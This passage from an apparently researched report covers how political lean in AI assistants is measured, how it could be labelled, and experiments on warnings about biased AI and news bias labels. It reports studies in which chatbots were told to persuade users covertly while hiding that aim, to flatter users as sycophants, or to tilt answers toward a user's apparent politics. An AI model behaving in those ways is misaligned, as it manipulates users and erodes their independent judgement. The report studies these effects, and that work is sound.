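The Princeton test of ChatGPT's memory, run just before the 2026 midterms, was more realistic. Between October 31 and November 3, CITP recruited 160 participants in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. A browser extension used each person's own account to ask ChatGPT questions such as how the tariffs had affected the country or whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most. Participants described their politics to the researchers but not to ChatGPT, which could draw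 only on earlier conversations. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing whether memory had been on.

With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. Personalised answers differed from unpersonalised ones by about 0.1 points more on the seven-point scale than two unpersonalised answers differed from each other. Only two of 576 voting-advice answers openly recommended a candidate. The differences seemed to come from emphasis, and the researchers found no substantial change in tone or sources.

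The results are preliminary, but they are the best evidence from real accounts, and the effect is tiny. A label that was accurate for ChatGPT with memory off would still have been roughly accurate for most of these users with memory on. What people type into the question is a bigger threat to the accuracy of a fixed label.

Even a correct label wouldn't fully restore the information lost when an assistant adjusts an answer to please its user. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models this case mathematically. In the model, people who expect the adjustment can correct for its predictable part, but they still learn less because the AI's advice depends less on the facts.

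### Neutral compared with whom

Every lean score depends on someone's choice of zero point. Exler and colleagues gave the five main groups in the Bundestag evenly spaced positions according to where they sit: the Left Party at −100%, the Social Democrats at −50%, the Greens at 0, the Christian Democrats at +50% and the far-right AfD at +100%. This puts the Greens at the centre of the scale, although the paper describes them as centre-left. A model that agreed only with the Greens would score zero, and so would one that agreed equally with all five groups.

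According to the paper, the real parliament scores 37% to the right on that scale, though applying the paper's formula to the official 2025 seat counts gives about 21%. By either figure, a model that scored zero would be well to the left of the parliament Germans had just elected. The models' measured lean would have been larger if the researchers had used the election result as the midpoint.

American tests have the same difficulty. The Post counted an argument for conquering territory as right-leaning, although the LessWrong author thinks most Republicans would reject it. The author's rule, which keeps a question only if at least 30% of each party takes the expected side, is more sensible but still measures answers against today's two parties, whose positions change. Many Republicans used to defend free trade, so a model that repeated the same criticism of tariffs for ten years could be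 scored as moving left. A position on public health insurance that sounds left-wing in Houston is common among conservatives in London.

One solution is to put the comparison into the label, as in "On most Pew survey questions, this model's answers are closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans." Anyone could check this claim, but it is long for a label. A narrow label such as "leans towards abolition" is shorter and needs no party as a reference point, though it still needs a rule for how much emphasis on one side is too much.

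Lean is harder to measure when one side has better evidence, because a lean score alone can't distinguish a model that favours that side from one that follows the facts. The Decoder raises this objection to the Post's test, noting that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus.

Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, a project page by David Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, proposes to score the two separately. Viewpoint preference (VP) is how strongly a model favours some views, people or institutions. Epistemic integrity (EI) is how well it weighs evidence, recalls facts, represents other people's arguments and makes forecasts. They combine the two into a measure of bias:

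ideological bias = VP × (1 − EI)

If two models have the same preference of 0.6, the one with an integrity score of 0.9 has a bias of 0.06, and the one with a score of 0.5 has a bias of 0.30. A model with perfect integrity has no bias, however strongly it favours one side. That works for vaccines or tariffs but badly for the death penalty, where a model could get every fact right, describe both sides fairly and still recommend abolition every time because it puts more weight on the risk of executing the innocent. The formula would give that model a bias of zero, but users would still want to know that it always favours abolition.

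The more useful part of the project is the two researchers' "turnabout test". They show a model the same evidence twice, changing only the political cue, and check whether its verdict changes. Because the test compares the model's verdicts with each other, nobody has to decide where the political centre is.

By 2026, turnabout tests had covered thirty models. When the political cue concerned a person, such as the author of a mathematical proof or the owner of a CV, the models favoured left-leaning people only modestly, and more capable models did so less. When the evidence itself was framed politically, as with news articles or data on whether a policy had worked, the lean to the left was larger, and it was no smaller in more capable models. Instructions to ignore the political cues helped only partly. A label based on such a result could read "judges the same evidence more favourably when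 it supports the left". It would cover only one kind of slant, because a turnabout test does not detect arguments that a model leaves out.

### Whether a model can report its own lean

Törnberg and Schimmel's results give some reason to doubt that asking an assistant to state its own lean could replace this testing. When they asked the models to describe the likely person behind a question with no preface, 94% of 353 descriptions named a researcher, pollster or academic. Before answering 30 of the most partisan questions, the models also had to say which option the asker wanted to hear. They named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time when the question had no preface, and 19% of the time when the asker was a conservative Republican.

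The researchers take this as a sign that models treat a political test as coming from someone who wants left-leaning answers. They are cautious about this interpretation because a model's account of itself can differ from the computation that produced its answer. But if a model's answers shift with the apparent wishes of the person asking, its self-description may well shift too. An assistant might say it leans left when a conservative asks and deny it when a progressive does. Researchers could easily test this by asking the same model about its lean under several user identities, then comparing each reply with the lean measured in its answers under the same identity.

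A second model that reads the finished answer is a better candidate because it can point to specific text. In the LessWrong rerun, Claude Fable 5 agreed with 85% of GPT-5.6 Sol's first judgements. Most of the disagreements arose because Fable credited answers with covering "both sides" when they mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little weight. The turnabout tests are a reason for caution, because if models judge politically framed evidence more kindly when it favours the left, a model that grades political answers could make the same error.

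### One label per assistant or one per answer

A fixed label for a whole assistant can be based on thousands of test answers, so errors in individual judgements mostly average out. But the label will be wrong about many particular answers. GPT-5.5 gave both sides in 17% of its answers even in the Post's harsh test, and Grok's answers leaned in both directions. Labelling each answer separately would avoid this problem, but users would then see every error of judgement.

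A hypothetical example shows how quickly the errors add up. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 answers are slanted and that an AI judge is right 80% of the time on slanted and fair answers alike. It correctly flags 240 of the slanted answers and misses 60, but it also wrongly flags 140 of the 700 fair ones. Of the 380 flags users see, 240, or 63%, are correct. If the judge gets the direction wrong on one in ten of those 240, only 57% of all flags are right about both the slant and its direction.

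The result depends as much on how common slant is as on how good the judge is.

| Slanted answers per 1,000 | Judge's accuracy | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80% | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 300 | 95% | 285 | 35 | 89% |
| 100 | 95% | 95 | 45 | 68% |

The second row shows a problem with combining correction and labels on every answer. If a developer cut slanted answers from 300 to 100, its assistant would be much better, but more than two-thirds of the judge's flags would then be false. The developer could tell the judge to flag only blatant cases. If that judge caught half of 300 slanted answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the fair ones, 81% of its flags would be correct, but 150 slanted answers would go unlabeled.

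The expert-calibrated judge in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* has an F1 score of 0.86 on neutrality, higher than the 0.71 the invented judge would have in the first row. The comparison is rough because F1 also depends on the share of test texts that are slanted, and that share may be far smaller in live traffic.

Labels by topic are a workable compromise. A tester can ask a model many versions of a question about the death penalty, with neutral and loaded wording, from users who state their politics and users who don't. The tester can then publish the range of results along with the average. Törnberg and Schimmel similarly call bias a "response profile" that auditors have to map across realistic users. The label might read: "In tests on the death penalty, this assistant usually favoured abolition, but it often switched sides for users who said they were conservative." Current evidence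 can support such a label, provided someone repeats the tests whenever the model changes.

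## What happens when people are warned about a biased AI

An accurate label about slant is worth showing only if it changes how people read the answers. Ideally, it would help them resist misleading answers and still learn from accurate ones. Researchers have mostly tested warnings on a more extreme case than everyday slant. They instruct an AI to push people towards a position, warn some participants about it, and compare how far the two groups' opinions move.

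### Warnings about an AI that is trying to persuade

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI for at least three exchanges. The AI argued against their initial opinion, or for a randomly chosen side if that opinion was near the middle. In one experiment GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, and in the other Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 issues, including the death penalty for murder.

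Before the chat, some participants read a general warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may "present information in a biased or selective way". In the Grok experiment, another group read the same text plus a directional warning, "the AI was instructed to persuade you to AGREE" (or "DISAGREE"), followed by the question they were about to discuss.

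The general warning reduced opinion change by 1.8 points in the housing experiment and by 3.2 points in the Grok experiment, although the second figure just missed statistical significance. Adding the direction of the bias to the warning increased the reduction to 3.5 points. Across both experiments, warnings reduced opinion change by 48%, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 60%.

The finding that warnings reduced the AI's influence is well supported, but "by half" is a looser estimate. The 48% is a weighted average of percentages from 32 separate comparisons. In raw points, people who saw no warning moved by about 8.4, and warnings removed about 2.1 of that, or 24%. This is a crude check because the two averages weight the experiments differently. Some of the 8.4 points may not be persuasion, since people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and the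 AI nearly always argued toward the milder answer.

The directional warning did no detectably better than the general one (p = 0.86). This is discouraging for lean labels but not conclusive. Both estimates have margins of error of more than three points, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Also, an AI instructed to argue for one side reveals its direction in its first message. Naming the direction could help more when a calm answer merely omits deterrence and victims' families, because the reader gets no such clue.

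*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a much more explicit disclosure on 1,500 British adults in July 2026. Each participant discussed one of 60 policies with a chatbot running GPT-5.6 Terra, which was instructed to persuade them with facts and evidence and to conceal that goal. One group saw no label. Another saw a card and a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI. A third saw the same card plus a notice that the chatbot "is instructed to change your opinion", the position it would argue for, and part of its instructions, including the order to hide its aim. Participants had to keep the card on screen for at least ten seconds.

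| What participants saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label identifying the chatbot as an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same label plus the chatbot's aim, position and instructions | 6.3 points |

The plain AI label made no difference, probably because at least 98% of people in every group realised that they were talking to an AI. Almost 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. The researchers estimated that the fuller disclosure reduced persuasion on all 60 policies, but it's unclear from the experiment which part of the disclosure mattered. Most people would be wary if they read that a chatbot had been told to hide its purpose, and that warning would rarely be true of an ordinary assistant.

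Labels that only identify a text as AI-written have also failed to make it less persuasive outside conversations with AI. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a short AI-written argument about a policy, such as paying college athletes, and labelled it as the work of an AI model, labelled it as the work of a human expert, or left it unlabelled (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them*). The original paper, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), reports that the arguments moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels had no significant effect on persuasion, judgements of accuracy or willingness to share, although 94.6% of the people who saw a label believed it. However, the AI label described the model as an expert trained in US policy, so it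 may have increased trust in the argument as much as it reduced it.

Older findings are more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, cites one experiment in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI instead of a human. It cites another in which disclosure made little difference to how persuasive people found messages tailored to their personality. Such labels may have become less effective as people got used to AI. But an "AI wrote this" label gives no information about slant, so its failure to reduce persuasion is only weak evidence against labels that disclose a slant.

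### A warning that also blocks accurate corrections

People who resist an AI more can also learn less from it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Over three rounds of conversation, ChatGPT, running GPT-4.1, tried to persuade each person of the consensus view among academic economists. Its instructions were to be as persuasive as possible without fabricating evidence.

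A quarter of the participants were told nothing about bias beforehand. Another quarter read a notice that did not say which way the AI leaned. It said that no system is perfectly neutral and that companies work to reduce bias, and it advised participants to use the answers as an aid and not to take them as the final word on disputed subjects.

The remaining participants read that ChatGPT might be biased against their own party. Republicans read that models often learn from left-leaning news, academic sources and progressive websites, which "could lead to subtle biases against conservative positions". Democrats read a matching text about cable news, X and conservative websites. A stronger version of the warning added details about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans learned that he had compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and they saw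 a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats learned that he had donated $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and they saw a photo of him with Trump.

| What participants read first | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about bias | 1.20 | |
| Undirected notice | Not detectably different | None detectable |
| Warning of bias against their party | 0.93 | 23% |
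| The same warning plus Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% |

The share of people who abandoned the misconception completely fell from 34.4% with no warning to 22.1% with the strongest one. Here the AI was explaining mainstream economics without inventing evidence, so most of what the warning blocked was learning. (Economists' consensus can be wrong, of course, and some of the six beliefs involve values as well as facts.)

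Users kept engaging with the AI after being warned. The researchers had another AI model compare the transcripts in pairs, and people who had read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more than those who had read nothing about bias. They were not noticeably more dismissive. Similarly, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who knew the chatbot's aim reported more counterarguing and stayed in the conversation slightly longer. This engagement is reassuring, but arguing back is useful only when the AI is wrong or one-sided, and in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment arguing back was associated with keeping a mistaken belief.

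The experiment also shows how much harm a wrong label could do. Republicans and Democrats read opposite warnings about the same model, and the research in the previous section suggests that the warning shown to Democrats probably had the direction wrong. Yet it reduced persuasion among Democrats at least as much as the other warning did among Republicans. The participants seem to have reacted to what they read about the AI rather than to a slant they had detected in its answers. After the experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison told everyone that research on the direction of AI bias was inconclusive, but a commercial label would come with no such correction.

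### Warnings that did not work

Warnings have been least successful when an AI helps people write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, describes two experiments that Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran with 2,582 participants. As people wrote about a social or political issue, an AI assistant suggested text that favoured one side. For example, if the question was whether the death penalty should be legal, the assistant might suggest text opposing it, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

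Participants' attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, even among those who used none of the suggested text. Most people noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them. Warning people about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, did not reduce the shift. Williams-Ceci notes in PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people already see such suggestions in Gmail, Google Docs and social media.

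Flattery is another difficult case. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their own lives with a sycophantic AI, meaning one that agrees with users and flatters them. It was a version of GPT-4o with instructions to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable. Depending on the group, participants saw no banner above the chat or one of these:

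- **AI disclosure:** "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- **Sycophancy warning:** a notice that the chatbot is AI, followed by "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- **Warning with consequences:** the sycophancy warning plus a sentence about harm to social relationships and well-being.

The plain AI disclosure had no measurable effect. The Decoder reports that in an earlier study of sycophancy, knowing that advice came from an AI did not protect people from its influence either. The two sycophancy warnings made people trust the chatbot less and see it as less objective, but did not reliably make them less sure that they had been in the right, or more willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

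The gap between perception and influence is smaller than the paper's title implies. The warning with consequences lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, which was not. The team had decided in advance to declare that a warning had no meaningful effect only if they could rule out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. They could not rule that out for either sycophancy warning's effect on people's belief that they were in the right, so the result is inconclusive. The safer reading is that any protection was small. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite work by Marvel and Ju in which warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produces in political discussions, a topic closer to slant.

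Noticing bias without a warning may not protect people either. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 299 Republicans and Democrats talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Participants asked about obscure policies, such as covenant marriage, and divided a city's budget between public safety, education, veterans and welfare. Their opinions and budgets generally moved towards the model's side, often even when that side opposed their own party. For example, Democrats who talked to the conservative model moved 5.5% of the budget to veterans and took 5.7% from education.

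Afterwards, 54% of the people who had used a biased model recognised that it was biased, and they had been swayed about as much as those who didn't. This is limited evidence that noticing a bias doesn't help, partly because the groups were small. The people who received the most one-sided replies were also probably the most likely both to notice the bias and to be swayed by it, which could hide a benefit from noticing. And a label shown at the start would let people read every answer more carefully, while someone who spots the bias at the end of a conversation has already read the answers without that warning.

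In the budget task, the liberal and conservative models used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but differed in emphasis, which makes the experiment especially relevant to slant. The conservative model focused more on safety and security. Fisher and colleagues also found some sign that people who said they knew more about AI than average were swayed less, but only in a few comparisons.

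### Why the results conflict

The successful and unsuccessful warnings differ in several ways at once, so no single comparison can explain the conflict.

| Experiment | What the AI did | What the warning was about | Change in the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand | Usually argued against the user's view | AI that persuades or selects information | Fell by about half |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Argued for a campaign's policy | The chatbot's aim, position and instructions | Fell by about half |
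| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Corrected the user's economic belief | Bias against the user's party | Fell by 23–28% |
| *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* | Suggested text for the user to write | Bias in the AI | No detectable fall |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Took the user's side in a personal conflict | Agreement even when the user is wrong | No reliable fall |

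Warnings may have failed against biased autocomplete because people were writing with the AI rather than conversing with it. The suggestions had more influence when people wrote with them than when they read them as static text, so part of the effect came from putting the AI's view into one's own words. A warning encourages people to doubt the AI, but a sentence in their own essay may no longer feel like the AI's. If so, that is a reason to be cautious about labels on assistants that draft speeches or letters to politicians. But co-writing can't explain the sycophancy results, which came from conversations.

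A warning about a biased AI can reduce persuasion even if it doesn't reveal an intention to persuade. DiGiuseppe and Robison's milder warning described only an accidental skew in training data, and it still cut persuasion by 23%. This counts against the idea, which persuasion knowledge theory might suggest, that warnings work only when they reveal such an intention. A lean label would also describe a slant without alleging intent, so it could presumably change how people respond too.

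However, the AI in all five experiments had instructions to take a side. Everyday slant is probably weaker, so a warning would have less influence to remove. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an experiment with 3,160 people, gives the best indication of this. For eight weeks, a chatbot quietly argued against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up. Their opinions moved by the equivalent of about one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation with an openly persuasive chatbot.

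People also perceived far less bias in the covert chatbot, rating it only about 0.1 standard deviations more biased than an ordinary one, compared with 1.28 for open persuasion. If a label halved the covert effect, the effect on the average user would fall by half a percentage point. Effects of this size could matter in a close election, but no user would notice the difference. The covert chatbot was still following instructions and was deliberately restrained, so it only approximates slant that nobody planned. It also covered one issue, whereas an assistant with a consistent lean could affect users' views on many.

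Tone explains some of the conflict. DiGiuseppe and Robison's undirected notice and Orchinik and Rand's general warning both left out the direction of the bias, yet only the warning worked. Much of the notice reassured people that companies try to reduce bias, while the warning focused on manipulation and selective evidence. The "can make mistakes" lines under today's chatbots are closer to the notice, and people see them every day, so they probably do little to counter slant.

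Strong wording alone isn't enough to make a warning work. Ibrahim and colleagues kept a blunt one-sentence warning on screen throughout the conversation and found no reliable change in the AI's influence.

In the sycophancy experiment, people judged their own conduct, and those judgments may be harder to shift with a warning banner than opinions about housing policy. The AI also agreed with them, so heeding the warning meant giving up a welcome conclusion. Orchinik and Rand's AI usually opposed the user, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's always did, so a warning gave those users a reason to keep a view they already liked.

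This explanation fits most of the results, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that their disclosure worked differently for people who already supported the policy. When users reveal their politics, models often shift their answers towards those views. If the explanation is right, a lean label would be least effective for these users.

### What warnings do to trust

The experiments don't suggest that users stop trusting an assistant altogether, at least after a single warning. A developer might hesitate to publish a label for fear of losing that trust.

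Orchinik and Rand measured trust in generative AI in general before and after the conversation. Warnings lowered it by 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, which was not statistically significant, and the data are hard to reconcile with a fall of more than about 2.4 points. DiGiuseppe and Robison found a significant but small fall in trust in AI chatbots, 0.10 standard deviations, after their strongest warning. That warning may have lowered trust more because it attacked ChatGPT's political neutrality and its maker's politics, while Orchinik and Rand's warnings described what people can make any model do.

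Warnings changed people's feelings about the particular chatbot more than their general trust. Sycophancy warnings lowered moral trust in the chatbot (roughly, belief in its honesty and good faith) by up to 0.18 standard deviations. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who knew the chatbot's aim felt about five points colder towards it on a 100-point scale and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign behind it, though anger stayed low. A company that expects this reaction has a reason to keep its label vague.

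The more worrying result is that people who saw the strongest warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment were 0.20 standard deviations less willing to use ChatGPT again to challenge their own opinions. Someone who reads that an assistant favours the other party may stop asking it the questions where that party's arguments would be most useful. All the trust results come from one sitting, so they don't show whether seeing the same label every day would gradually reduce trust or whether people would stop noticing it.

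A fall in trust can be good, since people who trust a slanted assistant completely ought to trust it less. But a warning improves discernment only if it lowers trust in slanted answers more than in fair ones. None of these experiments tested that directly, because they paired each warning with only one kind of AI behaviour.

### When a warning does more good than harm

A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose that a warning cuts misleading influence by 48%, as in Orchinik and Rand's experiments, and accurate influence by 28%, as DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest warning did. Let s be the share of an assistant's influence that is misleading, and suppose that misleading and accurate answers move people equally far. The warning then removes more misleading influence than accurate influence if:

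0.48s > 0.28(1 − s)

This simplifies to s > 0.28 ÷ 0.76, so the warning leaves users better informed overall only if more than about 37% of the opinion change is misleading. If an assistant produced 100 units of opinion change and 30 were misleading, the warning would remove 14.4 misleading units and 19.6 accurate ones, leaving users worse informed. If 50 were misleading, it would remove 24 misleading units and 14 accurate ones, leaving users better informed.

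The 37% is an illustration and should not guide policy by itself, because the two studies are not strictly comparable. They used different warnings, topics, models and scales. Orchinik and Rand's AI was one-sided, but its arguments were not necessarily misleading, and they note that most of the issues they used have reasonable arguments on both sides. Nobody in their experiments received a correction, so their warning might have reduced the influence of accurate information by much more or much less than 28%.

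The threshold also moves a lot within the studies' own margins of error.

| Figures used | Cut in misleading influence | Cut in accurate influence | Warning helps if the misleading share exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 48% | 28% | 37% |
| Ends of the confidence intervals that favour warnings | 60% | 16% | 21% |
| Ends of the confidence intervals that count against warnings | 37% | 40% | 52% |
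| Crude 24% estimate from raw points | 24% | 28% | 54% |

A warning that cut both kinds of influence equally would have a threshold of exactly 50%. It would make people more sceptical of everything without improving their judgement. The main estimate falls below 50% only because it combines a larger number from one study with a smaller number from another, so it is not evidence that any single warning improves judgement.

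The sum also gives equal weight to gaining a false belief and missing a true one. Someone who thinks being misled is twice as bad would use 0.96 instead of 0.48, and the threshold would fall to about 23%. For advice on vaccines, where a missed correction can be dangerous, it would make sense to give more weight to missing a true belief.

Nobody has measured s for ordinary use, but some evidence suggests it is low on factual questions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that when a choice had an objectively correct answer, talking to an AI made people more accurate on average, even though the model tended to agree with them. The paper adds that the result could be different for subjects tied to people's identities, such as politics. If a true but one-sided answer about the death penalty sways a user, whether it misled them depends on whether the missing arguments would have changed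 their mind.

This favours a narrow notice over a permanent warning. A warning under every conversation also covers answers about tax forms and chemistry, where an assistant is mostly right and suspicion mostly harms users. A notice limited to topics with a measured slant would apply where s is higher. Listing the arguments an answer left out would give people something more useful to do than dispute whatever answer they see.

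One experiment could replace most of this arithmetic. Researchers would have a model write a balanced and a slanted answer to the same question, without telling it to persuade anyone. They would give each participant one of the answers and show a lean label to half of each group. They would then test whether readers of the slanted answer could name the arguments it left out, and whether the label made readers of the balanced answer learn less.

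## What bias labels and source ratings have done for news readers

News readers have had lean labels for more than a decade, so trials on news can fill some of the gaps left by the experiments on AI. These trials measure what people choose to read, what they notice and believe, and whom they trust. A label can change one of these outcomes without changing the others.

### How three companies rate the news

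AllSides, an American company, sorts news outlets into five groups from left to right. In its blind surveys, Americans with different politics judge articles without seeing which outlet published them. A staff panel with members from the left, centre and right also reviews outlets. AllSides rates only political lean, and it warns that a centre rating does not mean an outlet is unbiased.

Ad Fontes Media, also American, scores both lean and reliability. Three analysts, one each from the left, centre and right, read an article and score its lean from −42 to +42 and its reliability from 0 to 64. The company places each outlet on a chart by averaging the scores of many of its articles.

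NewsGuard rates only reliability. Its journalists check each site against nine criteria, including whether it corrects errors, avoids deceptive headlines, discloses who owns it and does not repeatedly publish false content. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (Aslett, Guess and colleagues, 2022) lists all nine. Scores run from 0 to 100. In 2020, NewsGuard's browser extension showed a green shield for sites scoring 60 or more and a red one for sites below 60. More than 41% of the roughly 5,000 rated sites were red.

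An AllSides label covers a whole outlet, or its whole news section, so it can be wrong about a particular article. It also defines the centre by what Americans currently consider the middle. Critics of Ad Fontes complain that its chart makes moderation look like accuracy, because outlets with little lean tend to appear near the top and strongly partisan ones near the bottom. That pattern may be real, but being moderate doesn't make a claim truer. The scores also look more precise than they can be, since they come from a few people's judgements of a sample of articles.

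The main criticism of NewsGuard is that it works against right-leaning sites. American conservatives make this accusation, among them Brendan Carr, who became chairman of the Federal Communications Commission in 2025. In 2020 NewsGuard gave green shields to Fox News and CNN, and red ones to the right-wing Gateway Pundit and the left-wing Daily Kos, so it wasn't simply sorting sites by party. But these examples don't settle the dispute. If right-leaning sites score lower on average, the cause could be the rater's politics or the sites' standards, and it's impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

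For readers worried about slant, NewsGuard has a simpler limitation: none of its nine criteria is about which side a site favours.

### What people choose to read

Aslett and colleagues ran the most realistic trial of source ratings. In summer 2020, they recruited Americans for a survey and offered a random group an incentive to install NewsGuard's browser extension. The extension showed rating shields beside links in search results and social media feeds for three to four weeks. A second survey had 3,337 respondents, and 968 participants also shared records of the websites they visited.

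The shields had no detectable effect on how often the average person visited reliable or unreliable sites, or on the average score of the news they read. All the estimated effects were below 0.08 standard deviations.

Most participants had little room to improve. In the weeks before the trial, more than 65% of them visited no unreliable news sites, and the news that participants read already had an average reliability score of 87.6. They also probably saw few shields, since the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages.

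The tenth of participants with the least reliable news diets may have benefited. Their average score rose by 5.4% during the trial and by 8.6% in the two weeks after July 1, when NewsGuard began charging and the free shields lost their colours. A lasting improvement would suggest that people had learned something about the sites. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and the group included fewer than 100 of the 968 participants.

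Labels that show lean create a different risk, because readers can use them to find their own side. In the second of two experiments in *Political bias indicators and perceptions of news* (Bruchmann, Vincent and Folks, 2023), participants said how likely they would be to choose left, centre or right-leaning articles if they had a bias indicator.

| Participants | Left-leaning article | Centre article | Right-leaning article |
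|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 4.55 | 4.99 | 3.73 |
| Conservatives | 4.08 | 5.26 | 5.17 |

The scale runs from 1 to 7. Both groups liked the idea of centre articles, but both also preferred articles from their own side to those from the other. These ratings are predictions about future behaviour, and the experiment did not measure what people would have chosen without an indicator, so it can't show that labels make one-sided reading worse.

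A 2018 study by Gao, Xiao and colleagues, *To label or not to label*, tested stance labels, which mark an article's political side, and credibility labels, which mark whether it is trustworthy. Stance labels seemed to make people more likely to pick articles they agreed with, even though sites use such labels to encourage readers to explore the other side. They could also make fake news look more trustworthy. Credibility labels did little to counter either problem.

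Labels on state-controlled media may have changed what people share. Twitter began labelling these outlets' accounts in August 2020. Fan Liang and colleagues examined nearly 50,000 tweets from Chinese state media and found that users shared them less after the labels appeared, especially when the tweets were political. But Twitter stopped recommending these accounts at the same time, so the drop can't be attributed to the labels alone.

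### What people notice and believe

Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues (2022), in *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, compared a lean label with two other aids. They gave 985 Americans a biased article about guns or abortion from Breitbart, HuffPost or the Washington Post, without naming the source. Participants saw any combination of the following, or none of them:

- a message before the article that began "Beware of biased news coverage"
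- highlighting on biased phrases, with an explanation of the bias when the reader moved the cursor over them
- a bar after the article that showed where the source stood on AllSides' left-right scale

The highlighting and the opening message made people rate the article as more biased, and the highlighting had the larger effect. The bar had no significant effect on these ratings. It did help people recognise which side the article was on, although most could already tell.

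Readers can therefore learn from a label which way an article leans without becoming any more aware of how its wording favours that side. This may be partly because the bar came after the article, when people had already read the loaded phrases.

All the articles were biased, so higher bias ratings could reflect either better judgement or suspicion of everything. None of the aids changed people's opinions on guns or abortion, but the articles hadn't changed them either, so the aids had no effect to counteract. Readers' own politics mattered more than any of the aids. People saw less bias in articles from their own side, and the aids did not reduce this difference.

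*Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, 2026) describes a better test of judgement. 214 Americans read nine short news statements about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, each with one of six indicators or with none. The researchers then removed the indicators and asked everyone to click on the biased words in six new statements about abortion. They compared the clicks with their own markings and gave each participant an F1 score, where 1 is a perfect match.

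| Indicator in the first part | What it showed | Average F1 score in the second part |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.43 |
| Bar | Share of biased words | 0.43 |
| Political scale | The outlet's lean, from AllSides | 0.45 |
| Emotion scale | Share of positive, negative and neutral language | 0.47 |
| Trust shields | A credibility score from 0 to 6 | 0.49 |
| Highlights | Which words were biased | 0.51 |
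| Gauge | Share of biased words, marked low, medium or high | 0.53 |

Only the highlights and gauge groups did reliably better than the control group. The control group, which had seen no indicator, found 25% of the biased words, and the highlights group found 37%. The highlights group was also slightly less likely to mark neutral words by mistake, so its members had become better at telling biased words from neutral ones. The study had only about 30 people in each group, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the political scale.

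The bar and the gauge showed the same percentages, but people who saw the bar rated the statements as less biased than the control group did. This is probably because a bar only a third full looks reassuring, even though the study classed anything above 30% as high bias. Readers face the same problem when a company publishes an even-handedness score of 95% without saying what a good score would be.

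*Enhancing Media Literacy* (2024), an earlier experiment, also trained readers with bias labels and tested them on unlabelled news. It compared labels from people with labels from an AI, and the human labels had larger effects. This is a reason not to let a model do all the highlighting, although the available models have since improved.

Highlighting would suit the contested-framing flag. But both experiments tested loaded wording, so they offer little guidance on slant by omission.

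Telling readers that an outlet is unreliable doesn't seem to correct specific false beliefs. Aslett and colleagues asked participants to judge six false and four true statements about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. NewsGuard's reliability shields did not change belief in either the false statements or the true ones.

Labels on individual false stories have a better record. Cameron Martel and David Rand combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants, some of whom saw fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false posts. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Readers who see "false" beside a headline know which claim to doubt, whereas those who see a red shield still have to work out which of the site's stories are wrong.

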